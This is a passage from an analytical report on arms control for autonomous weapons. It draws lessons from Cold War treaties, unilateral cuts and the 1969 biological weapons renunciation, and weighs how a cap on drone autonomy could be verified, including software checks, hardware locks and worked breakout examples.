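| States can check each other | Battleships: rivals could see them being built | Soviet biological weapons: a secret programme continued after the ban of 1972 |
| Few states need to agree | SALT I: two | Early firearms: too many states could obtain them |

The history of submarine warfare shows how a cap on autonomy could fail. Under the law of naval warfare, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the safety of the crew. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its stealth. In both world wars, Germany at first told its submarine commanders to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships, and in the First World War it ordered them to ram surfaced submarines. In the Second, merchant ships could also radio a submarine's position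 to British warships. German restraint collapsed within weeks. The United States abandoned the rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A drone capped at level 5 would have a similar weakness, because the enemy could jam its link to the operator or use the link's signals to locate the drone or the operator. The more a state obeyed the cap, the more its rival would gain by attacking these links. The cap might therefore hold in peacetime and fail soon after a war began. Negotiators could reduce this risk by exempting weapons that most need to act without a link, such as defences against incoming missiles, but each exemption would make the limit less clear.

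An unclear limit can be broken by accident, as the bombing of cities in 1940 shows. Britain and Germany were both trying to avoid open attacks on each other's cities, although British bombers were so inaccurate that they often hit civilians. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Germany then began the Blitz. Each side believed it was only retaliating, as can happen in a game of tit-for-tat when players misread each other's moves.

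The same countries had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's forces in any significant way. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of retaliation, a simple rule, and the knowledge that gas would not win the war. Armies in the First World War did not yet know this. The 1899 declaration also banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters and claimed to be complying.

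Weapons that select their own targets resemble bombing more than gas, in that a simple rule against them is hard to write. Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" would be too broad to work as a rule because armies will also use AI to maintain vehicles and process images. A rule that a person must approve every attack is clearer, although it leaves open how many targets one approval can cover. Scharre and Lamberth also note that early bans work better when they address a weapon's purpose than when they depend on technical details that may change. For example, a rule against weapons that target people might outlast one that specified a type of software.

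The survey's main finding counts against a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Many of the successes involved weapons of little military value, while armies now seem to regard autonomy as very valuable. But the naval and nuclear agreements limited some of the most valuable weapons of their time. They set ceilings or banned particular types, involved few states and applied to what states possessed in peacetime. Two or three leading powers could copy this approach by limiting the number of their largest autonomous systems, even if they could not agree on rules for using them in war. The approach would work less well for small drones, which many states and armed groups can make.

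The most important criterion, a weapon's military value, is also the hardest to apply in advance, because people often learn it only after using the weapon. Some of the explanations may partly reflect hindsight. Gas would have forced the enemy to fight in masks, which Scharre and Lamberth regard as a real advantage, so low military value alone cannot explain the restraint.

### Whether better relations came first

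Reductions may follow an improvement in relations. If so, rivals can reduce their arms only when their rivalry is already easing, and a treaty adds little. The timing of the Washington and INF treaties offers a partial test of this explanation.

This explanation fits Britain and the United States in 1922 well. They had recently fought on the same side, and British officials increasingly saw a war between them as theoretical. It fits Japan and the United States poorly. Katō Kanji, the president of Japan's Naval Staff College, believed that war with the United States was inevitable, and Japan's navy calculated the ratio it needed for that war. Japan signed mainly because it expected to lose an unlimited race. Hostile states can therefore agree to a reduction if the alternative is bad enough, although Japan was also the first to leave the treaty.

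The INF Treaty supports the explanation more strongly. Negotiations failed between 1980 and 1983, then succeeded between 1985 and 1987, after Gorbachev came to power. The missiles had changed little, so politics must account for part of the difference. But the terms of inspection had also changed, and a less suspicious Soviet government may have been more willing to admit inspectors. The treaty was signed about two years before the Berlin Wall fell and four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Relations had begun to improve, but each side still aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other.

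Better relations explain the later cuts more fully. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over conventional forces throughout the 1970s and 1980s but reached an agreement only as the Cold War was ending. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. SALT I, the clearest example of an agreement made in the middle of the rivalry, froze the number of launchers instead of reducing it. The pattern suggests that hostile rivals can stop building a weapon more easily than they can destroy the ones they have, although the Washington Naval Treaty is a partial exception.

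Agreements can also outlast the good relations that produced them. New START's numerical limits, if both governments kept to them, lasted through nearly four years of full-scale war in Ukraine until they expired. The treaty may have restrained the two governments, or they may have held back simply because building more weapons would have been slow and expensive. Expense would do less to deter states from exceeding limits on autonomous weapons that they can build or update cheaply, so compliance would depend much more on the treaty itself.

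## Unilateral reductions and whether rivals followed

States have also cut their arms without a treaty, hoping their rivals would follow. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this between 1969 and 1991. One attempt brought matching cuts within eight days, but after another, the rival secretly expanded the kind of arsenal the first state had given up.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

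Tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, have less reach than the long-range forces that START limited. Each superpower still had thousands of them deployed at the end of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, but keep nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) recounts that Gorbachev telephoned him on 5 October to describe Soviet cuts to much the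 same weapons. Gorbachev also promised a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 in the armed forces over five years, according to the diary of his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev.

These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. In a November 1991 assessment, reproduced by the Center for History and New Media, CIA analysts estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would require destroying almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads. They doubted that he could carry out the pledges and expected him to ask the United States for help.

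Both governments had their own reasons for these cuts. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) says that Bush acted partly because he feared the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal. Gorbachev had survived a coup attempt in August, and the CIA thought he wanted to show that he was still in charge. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for responding closely matched Washington's. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that Gorbachev had suggested similar steps years earlier.

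The weapons had also lost much of their value. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so American artillery shells in Germany could mainly reach countries that were no longer enemies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* describes some of Bush's senior officials as dismissive of tactical nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued since the mid-1980s for a ban on ship-launched cruise missiles.

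Some of the cuts were smaller than they appeared. Gorbachev said he would take 503 long-range missiles off alert, but according to a CIA document on the website The Black Vault, the Soviet Union had already deactivated some of them. Civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage. The United States did not decide to retire these warheads until 2010, so for almost two decades it could have returned them to its fleet.

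### Whether Russia kept its pledges

The 1991 pledges were only politically binding, and neither side could verify them, as Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Nearly three decades later, experts' estimates of Russia's tactical arsenal still ranged from 1,000 to 6,000 warheads. If that was what remained after a 75 per cent cut, the Soviet Union would have started with between 4,000 and 24,000. To judge whether Russia had completed its cuts, an outsider would need to know both the starting and remaining totals, and Russia published neither.

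The *Annual Compliance Report* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accuses Russia of violating the pledges. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the US State Department later found Russia in compliance. The department had no obvious reason to favor Russia, so its finding is more persuasive than the accusation, but it does not make up for the lack of inspections.

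The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* lists an estimated 1,480 Russian tactical warheads in mid-2025. That is about three times the American stock, which the Congressional Research Service put at roughly 500 in 2019. Acton and colleagues say that Russia keeps the larger force to make up for what it sees as its weakness in conventional arms, and that the number of warheads may be rising. The initiatives seem to have produced a large reduction that lasted for decades, but they left an imbalance that neither government had agreed to and no means of correcting it.

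### Soviet troop cuts, 1988

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. He described the cut as unilateral and separate from the talks under way in Vienna (*U.N. Address*, excerpted in the Los Angeles Times, 1988). The Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband them. Gorbachev called the cuts "an invitation to work together", according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

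The Soviet Union was giving up about a tenth of its more than 5 million troops. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* calculated that it would still have more than twice as many as the United States. The essay also pointed out that a shortage of recruits made such a large force hard to maintain, and that the cuts might fall on construction brigades rather than combat units. The withdrawal of 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe was harder to dismiss, because those were the forces best placed for a surprise attack on NATO.

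The United States did not match the cut. President-elect Bush told Gorbachev he needed a little time to review the issues. In May 1989, almost six months after the speech, Bush proposed equal ceilings on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990. According to History News Network's *Gorbachev was prepared for rapid arms control progress*, the delay wasted at least a year in which the two sides could have made dramatic reductions. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* explains that Soviet conventional forces would still exceed NATO's after the cut, and that some of Bush's officials suspected a scheme to divide the alliance.

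The speech had a quicker effect on public opinion. Italian officials complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze that a fading Soviet threat would make it hard to keep up defence spending, according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018. *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that American military sources had the same worry about NATO allies. They feared the response Meadows hoped for, in which one side's cut lowers the other's goal.

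It is hard to tell how much of NATO's later reduction resulted from Gorbachev's unilateral cut. After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, the Soviet Union would probably have had to withdraw anyway. The cut may have helped by making the West less suspicious beforehand. But it was also a political risk for Gorbachev. Almost all his senior commanders had publicly opposed unilateral cuts in Europe, according to a Los Angeles Times article from the same week, and a long wait for NATO to respond could have strengthened their case.

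### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985–87

In 1985 Gorbachev made a first move that the United States refused to follow. He announced in July that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union kept its whole arsenal and could resume testing at any time. Gorbachev invited the United States to join the halt and extended it four times, once after the Chernobyl accident.

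The White House treated the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests as "a propaganda ploy", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* noted that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after it finished its tests for 1985. This objection was reasonable for the original five-month moratorium but became weaker with each extension. By December 1986 the Soviet Union had gone without testing for more than a year, while the United States had carried out 23 tests.

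Verification was only part of the disagreement over a moratorium on nuclear testing. In December 1985, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Time reported that Reagan replied by suggesting that experts from the two sides meet. But that same month, the White House said that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan also did not want to give up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says that a moratorium would have halted its development, but this is an overstatement because only some of the proposed defences needed nuclear explosions.

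The moratorium gained support in Congress. Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review* reported that in August 1986 the House voted to ban nuclear tests, against Reagan's wishes and in conflict with Senate votes. The House also passed four other arms control measures, so the moratorium was probably only one influence on its members.

By the end of 1986, Soviet officials wanted to resume testing. In a secret recommendation to the Communist Party's Central Committee, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they said the halt had great political importance but warned that a longer one might harm Soviet security. They may have exaggerated the harm to get their way, but because they were writing in private, the document is fairly good evidence that the moratorium was more than a gesture. The government announced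 that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987 but would stop again "on any day of any month" if the United States did (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests*, 1986). The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union tested three weeks later (Owens, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 1987).

The halt had lasted more than 18 months. Gorbachev had announced it in advance and continued it despite getting no response, much as Osgood's strategy recommends. He announced another halt, for one year, in October 1991, and Congress suspended American testing in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the United States had much less reason to develop new warheads.

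### The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. A six-month review had concluded that these weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal and could still threaten to use it in response to a biological attack.

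The Soviet Union publicly followed by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and production of such weapons, and became one of the treaty's three depositaries. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it secretly expanded its research. Zilinskas (2016), in *Biological Weapons in Soviet Union*, dates the decision to start a new programme, which used genetic engineering to create new strains for military purposes, to between 1969 and 1971, which would mean that the Soviet government made the decision before it agreed to the ban.

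Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992, about two decades after the decision. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other side discovers it within six years. The United States could hardly retaliate against a programme whose existence it could not prove.

The renunciation may also have sent the wrong message. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth acquiring, because they could become a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. If these were his main motives, and not a mutual reduction with the Soviet Union, the case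 is a less direct test of whether unilateral cuts lead rivals to follow. It is still evidence against the idea that a rival will lose interest in a weapon because the other side has given it up.

### Why some rivals followed

The table compares the four moves on three possible explanations. The judgements are rough, especially those about what a government wanted.

| First move | Military value of what the state gave up | Could the rival see the cut? | Did the rival already want to stop? | What the rival did |
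|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Partly | Yes | Announced similar cuts after eight days |
| Soviet troops, 1988 | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Proposed joint ceilings after almost six months and signed a treaty after nearly two years |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate, and higher as the halt went on | Yes | No | Kept testing |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low, according to the US review | Partly | No | Signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |

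In all four cases, the state that reduced first had a secure deterrent, so the table leaves that factor out. It helps to explain why governments dared to go first, and why the United States survived two decades of Soviet cheating on biological weapons. This fits Meadows' condition that the state must be able to survive its rival's advantage. But because the deterrent was present in every case, it cannot explain why some rivals followed and others did not.

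A weapon's low value to the state that gives it up also explains the first move better than the rival's response. American officials saw little use for either nuclear artillery or biological weapons, but the Soviet government responded very differently in the two cases. The response depends on how much the rival values the weapon. A state that gives up a weapon it considers useless may save money even if nobody follows, but it has no reason to assume that its rival also considers the weapon useless.

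Rivals did not always follow a reduction they could see. Seismometers could detect all but the smallest nuclear tests, so the United States had good evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but it continued its own tests. In 1991, by contrast, Gorbachev announced cuts in response to American ones long before he could have confirmed that the United States had destroyed its nuclear shells. The difficulty of verifying reductions still mattered. It allowed the Soviet biological programme to go undiscovered for years, and it is why experts still argue about Russia's tactical warheads.

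The remaining explanation, that the rival itself wanted to stop, fits all four cases best. It would be circular if the only evidence of that wish were that the rival stopped, but some of the evidence predates the rival's response. Gorbachev had proposed similar cuts years before 1991, and the White House explained in 1985 why it intended to continue testing. Four well-known cases are too few to establish a rule.

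If a rival already wants to stop, a first move can help both sides stop quickly. The INF Treaty took seven years to negotiate, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on how to inspect each other. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev skipped that step and exchanged pledges on tactical warheads, though neither could check the other's compliance. They needed to move quickly because the Soviet Union was about to break up, and a treaty might have come too late.

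### Whether a first move could work for autonomous weapons

A state with a nuclear deterrent might be able to give up autonomous weapons first and survive, but the deterrent would not give its rival a reason to follow. Unlike nuclear artillery in 1991, autonomous weapons are gaining in military value. The state could start with systems that its own commanders distrust, such as those most likely to attack the wrong target. If the rival had the same doubts about its own systems, it might welcome the chance to withdraw them too. In 1991, both the United States and the Soviet Union would have been in danger if the Soviets had lost control of their warheads, and an unreliable autonomous weapon could likewise frighten the state that owns it as well as its enemies. A rival that had made its systems reliable would not have this reason to follow.

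A cut in the number of large autonomous ships or aircraft would be about as easy to see as the withdrawal of Soviet tanks. A cap on autonomy would be more like the ban on biological weapons, because a state could break it in secret. The most worrying possibility is therefore that a rival only pretends to follow, since a state that kept reducing its forces in response to false promises would be in more danger than one whose rival had openly refused.

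None of the four first moves required a government to give up a weapon it needed in a war it was fighting. The United States was at war in Vietnam in 1969, but it was not using biological weapons there. A first move during a war could greatly weaken a state's attacks. In an invented example, a state launches 1,000 autonomous drones a month, and enemy jamming stops 20 per cent of them. If the state adopted a cap at level 5, the drones would need an operator's approval to attack, and jamming would stop 60 per cent. The state would then get 400 drones through each month instead of 800.

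The state would forgo about 107 attacks if the enemy adopted the same cap after eight days, the time Gorbachev took in 1991, and 7,200 if the enemy held out for 18 months, as the United States did over nuclear testing. The enemy would have good reason to wait, since every month of delay would bring it closer to victory.

Rivals can show restraint in wartime, as Britain and Germany did with poison gas in the Second World War. But neither relied on gas when the war began, so neither had to weaken its forces by going first. An army that already depended on autonomous drones to get through jamming would weaken itself at the front by giving them up first, before it knew whether its enemy would do the same.

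## Whether a limit on autonomy can be checked

A state that accepts a cap at level 5 promises that its drones will wait for an operator's approval before they attack, and its rival has to verify that they do. Verification worked reasonably well for battleships and missile silos, which were large and slow to build. But inspectors cannot see a drone's level of autonomy from the outside, and a state may be able to change it overnight.

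### Why a drone is harder to check than a missile

Inspectors examining a parked attack drone can see its camera, but a human pilot and a targeting program would use the same camera. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon's sensors may be visible while the algorithm that uses them is not. The inspectors therefore have to look at the software.

If the software complies, inspectors know only that the drone they examined complies today. The state may keep a forbidden version on a memory stick, and inspectors cannot search every computer in the country for it. After they leave, technicians can copy that version onto the whole fleet. Lamberth and Scharre note that this is far quicker and easier than building another missile.

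A thorough inspection could also help the rival in a war. Inspectors who examined the targeting software would learn which shapes or signals a drone looks for and how it reacts to jamming, and the rival could use this to design decoys and better jammers. This makes the trade-off between inspection and security especially severe for limits on autonomy.

Missile silos posed fewer of these problems, because satellites could count them and no state could build new ones quickly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards. It finds no equivalent way to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Some researchers study the internal workings of neural networks to understand what they are doing, but this research has not yet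 produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

To check a cap on autonomy, inspectors may only need to determine whether a drone can attack without approval, not predict everything it might do. If an electronic switch kept the warhead disarmed until an operator sent a code, inspectors could examine the switch and largely ignore the neural network. The drone's owner would have to build it that way, and inspectors would still have to make sure that nothing could bypass the switch.

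### How drones compare with other technologies

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, but some weapons are much easier to control than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with the two variables they later applied to AI. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the technology has spread. Distinguishability is high if the military version looks different, comes from different factories, appears in different places and takes a long time to make from the civilian version.

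Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about things outside the agreement when integration is high. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in the study.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
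| **Low distinguishability** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones from 2006 and cyber weapons: no agreements |

Drones have not always been in the last group. Vaynman and Volpe rate their distinguishability as high for the period from 1982 to 2006, when states agreed on limits they could check with their own intelligence. Cheap commercial drones then spread through many industries and military units. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to look for armed drones may now learn how much the country could produce in a war and which buildings to bomb. The inspector may also learn trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system.

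The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how these problems can prevent an agreement that both sides have reason to want. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States said it would not use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to prove it. Two later rounds of talks also failed. By 1984, the Reagan administration was arguing that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections might reveal too much.

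Some of the other evidence is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of agreements on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but they record no serious attempt to negotiate one, so states may never have wanted such a limit. The theory is also about telling military uses from civilian ones, while a cap on autonomy requires telling two military uses apart. An observer can see that an armed Altius at an air base is a weapon, but can't see whether it needs human approval to attack.

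This makes a cap harder to check than the theory alone suggests, but it makes a limit on large machines easier to check. An armed autonomous ship or a jet-sized drone has no close civilian equivalent, so it resembles the warships and aircraft that states have managed to limit. For such weapons, negotiators could copy the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which restricted when and where inspectors could go to limit what else they learned. Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about controlling AI therefore apply much more to targeting software than to the largest machines that carry it.

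### Checking the software

Inspectors might be able to check a drone's software without reading it by using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters a line. If the fingerprint matched that of an approved version, the two programs would almost certainly be the same. But someone would first have to establish that the approved version obeyed the limit, and a dishonest state could rig the drone to report a false fingerprint. Lamberth and Scharre hope there will eventually be a way to prove how software behaves without revealing private information.

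None of this prevents a state from updating the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest two remedies. One is a device on each weapon that would monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. This would require further technical progress, and a state would have to accept a rival's monitors on its weapons all the time. An enemy might also use the signal that carries the alerts to find the drone.

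The other remedy is to put the essential code into hardware, such as memory that nobody can rewrite or a chip that can do only one job. A state would then have to replace a part in every drone to remove the approval step. The rest of the software could still be updated, which a drone needs to cope with new kinds of jamming. But a state could secretly make thousands of replacement parts, so inspectors would have to watch the electronics factories and repair workshops as well as the drones. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that inspections will remain a weak option unless states can solve the problem of quick updates.

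### What states could limit instead

States could also limit something easier to observe than the software. No treaty has applied the limits in this table to autonomous weapons, so the entries are judgements and the times are rough estimates.

| Limit on | What checks would detect | What they would miss | Time needed to evade | What they would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Extra large aircraft and ships | Small drones in warehouses; any change in software | Weeks for small drones, years for large ships | Bases and the size of units |
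| Size, range and payload | Forbidden models at bases or in flight tests | Permitted models with forbidden software | Days to arm a civilian drone, years to develop a large model | The performance of each model |
| Production capacity | New assembly lines and bulk orders of parts | Civilian factories that could switch to weapons | Weeks to months | Factories to bomb; trade secrets |
| Communication links | Drones that cannot receive an approval | Drones that can also attack without one | None, if the software is already installed | Frequencies to jam |
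| Computing hardware | Processors above an agreed power | Targeting software that needs little computing | Weeks to months to replace processors | The design and suppliers of electronics |
| Tests and exercises | Large trials of attacks without approval | Simulations and small or indoor tests | None, if simulations are good enough | Tactics and reliability |
| Records of human approval | Attacks with no matching approval | Forged records; drones that do not need the approval they receive | Hours to days | Targets and the speed of decisions |

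Inspectors learn the least about autonomy from the limits that take longest to evade. For example, they can count large drones by satellite for years without learning whether any of them needs an operator. Records of approval are much more directly related to what the cap restricts, but a state can forge them or stop keeping them.

A ban on all armed small drones, whatever their software, would remove the need to check whether they are autonomous. Lamberth and Scharre suggest this for states that fear swarms of small drones that attack people. Some Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Under such a ban, however, states would have to give up piloted small drones that are armed, and the United States would have to cancel its bulk purchase of small drones. An army could still tie explosives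 to civilian drones.

Inspecting a drone's communication link is a partial test of compliance. A drone at level 5 has to receive an approval, so one that cannot receive messages cannot comply. A working link does not prove compliance, because the drone may still be able to attack when the link fails. Listening for radio signals during an exercise would not reliably show whether a drone has a link, because some piloted drones communicate through a fibre-optic cable and emit no radio signal.

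Records can show whether an operator had time to consider each attack before approving it. If an operator approved 300 attacks in an hour of an exercise, each got an average of 12 seconds, and inspectors could reasonably ask whether the operator considered them at all. But a rival could also learn from the records how quickly the state's forces choose targets, which would help an enemy that hoped to overwhelm them.

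A limit on the processors inside drones would stop only some kinds of autonomy. The Harpy could find enemy radars with the computers of the early 1990s, because a radar reveals its position by transmitting. Software that recognises a camouflaged tank needs much more computing power, at least for now.

Rules about behaviour are even easier to observe. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules for how autonomous ships act near other vessels, including clear signals before they use force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. The new agreement would give states a forum to share information about military systems that use machine learning.

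These rules could prevent accidents, and a rival could see a ship break them without inspecting its software. Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend limiting behaviour rather than capabilities, but acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. The rules can accompany a reduction in arms, but they don't remove any weapons themselves.

### Technical work on AI agreements

Most of the technical research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, not weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months. It divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing work a state declares matches its description, and that the state is not doing other work in secret. Verifying a cap on autonomy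 involves the same two tasks, since inspectors have to check that the declared drones run the declared software and that the state has no hidden fleet.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could offer separate evidence:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work.
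- Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, while a separate, secure computer repeated part of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations on their own.

Inspectors could compare the electricity a data centre uses with the computing a state declares. Suppose the centre uses enough electricity for 100 units of computing, but the declared projects account for only 70. Inspectors would have reason to ask about the other 30, though they could not tell from the power measurements what those units were for. If inspectors also repeated part of the declared work, the state would find it harder to cover the gap with an invented project.

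Some layers are much closer to ready than others. Intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowing all have precedents, although Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Some versions of the chip features are already common, but they have not been tested as a way to verify a treaty. The network and sensor methods still need research and suitable devices, and inspectors would also need small, secure computing clusters that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the chip and device layers until there is substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

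These methods are poorly suited to checking a cap on autonomous weapons. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Monitoring data centres might therefore catch a state training a large new model for its drones, but not technicians copying the finished model onto them. Training a small targeting program might take so little computing power that nobody would notice that either.

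Limits on computing also weaken over time. The computing needed to reach a given standard on one test of image recognition halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a state could use one chip to do what took 16 chips three years earlier.

The layers that depend on people would transfer more easily. If everyone who knew about a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 10 people would come out about 10 per cent of the time, and one shared by 200 about 87 per cent. Refitting a fleet in workshops would involve many people, but a software update might involve only a few until it was sent out, and a state could choose those few for their loyalty.

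### Illustration: breakout by software and by factory

In this invented example, States A and B each keep 1,000 drones under an autonomy cap at level 5. A drone that no longer needs approval is worth two that do, and a state gains by attacking if its force is worth more than 1.5 times the other's.

State A's technicians can update 200 drones a day. After two and a half days they have converted half the fleet, and the whole fleet is worth 1,500 capped drones. After five days it is worth 2,000. If State A instead kept to the cap and built 100 extra drones a month, it would need five months to reach 1,500 and ten months to reach 2,000. State B would then have 60 times as long to respond.

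Suppose State B needs 30 days to notice either breakout and start doing the same. If State A is building drones, it has only 1,100 drones to State B's 1,000 when State B starts, and the gap stops growing. If State A has updated its software instead, by then it has already had twice State B's strength for 25 days.

The next table shows how other limits would change the time State A needs to reach an advantage of 1.5 to 1.

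| Situation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Software update, 200 drones a day | 2.5 days |
| Approval step fixed in hardware, workshops refit 10 drones a day | 50 days |
| The same, but with extra workshops and a secret stock of parts, 50 drones a day | 10 days |
| New drones, 100 a month | 5 months |
| New drones, with production limited to 50 a month | 10 months |
| Software update if each state has only 200 drones | Half a day |
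| New drones, 100 a month, if each state has only 200 drones | 1 month |

Fixing the approval step in hardware gives State B 20 times as much warning, or four times as much if State A has prepared in secret. A limit on production lengthens the warning only for the kind of breakout that was already slow. Cutting the number of drones shortens the warning for both kinds, because State A has fewer to convert or build before it pulls ahead. Fearon's model has a lowest safe level for a similar reason. Two states that wanted to cap autonomy and cut numbers would therefore be wise to change the hardware before making deep cuts.

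Continuous monitoring would let State B respond sooner, though it would not slow State A. If State B learned of the update after one day and could convert its own drones equally fast, State A's lead would never exceed 1,200 to 1,000. But to respond that quickly, State B would need tested autonomous software ready to install. Both states would have to keep the forbidden capability in reserve to deter each other from using it, and neither could be sure that the other's reserve was only for defence.

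### When imperfect verification is enough

No inspection system would catch every violation, but it might not need to. Katzke and Futerman, writing about superintelligence, argue that if both states prefer joint restraint, verification may mainly have to establish some initial trust, which then grows as each state sees the other keep the agreement. That is plausible in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by cheating whatever the other does, inspectors have to make cheating risky or not worth the effort.

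Random inspections can do this even if they cover only a small part of the fleet. Suppose inspectors examine 30 randomly chosen drones from State A's 1,000 and can recognise forbidden software. As before, a converted drone is worth two unconverted ones.

| Drones with forbidden software | Gain in strength | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 96% |
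| 500 | 50% | Almost 100% |

State A could probably convert ten drones without being caught, but it would gain almost nothing. If it converted enough to matter, inspectors would almost certainly find out. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, inspectors would have to examine about 260 drones, which would expose far more of State A's secrets for little extra safety.

This reasoning fails if State A can convert the fleet between inspections. It could keep all 1,000 drones within the cap, pass every inspection and install the forbidden software a few days before an attack. Occasional inspections are therefore much more useful against a slow refit or a hidden factory than against an overnight update.

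A small violation may also bring a large advantage. Ten drones that could find a rival's mobile missile launchers might matter more than 500 that could attack trucks, so an agreement would need stricter checks on weapons that threaten nuclear forces. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor strong allies can also tolerate fewer undetected violations.

False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. Suppose two states each make 20 permitted software updates a year, and the monitors wrongly report 2 per cent of them as violations. That would produce about eight false alarms in a decade. If one state also cheated once in that time and the monitors caught it, eight of the nine alarms would be false. Lamberth and Scharre worry that a state might make an innocent update on the eve of a conflict and set off an alarm when its rival was least willing to believe an explanation.

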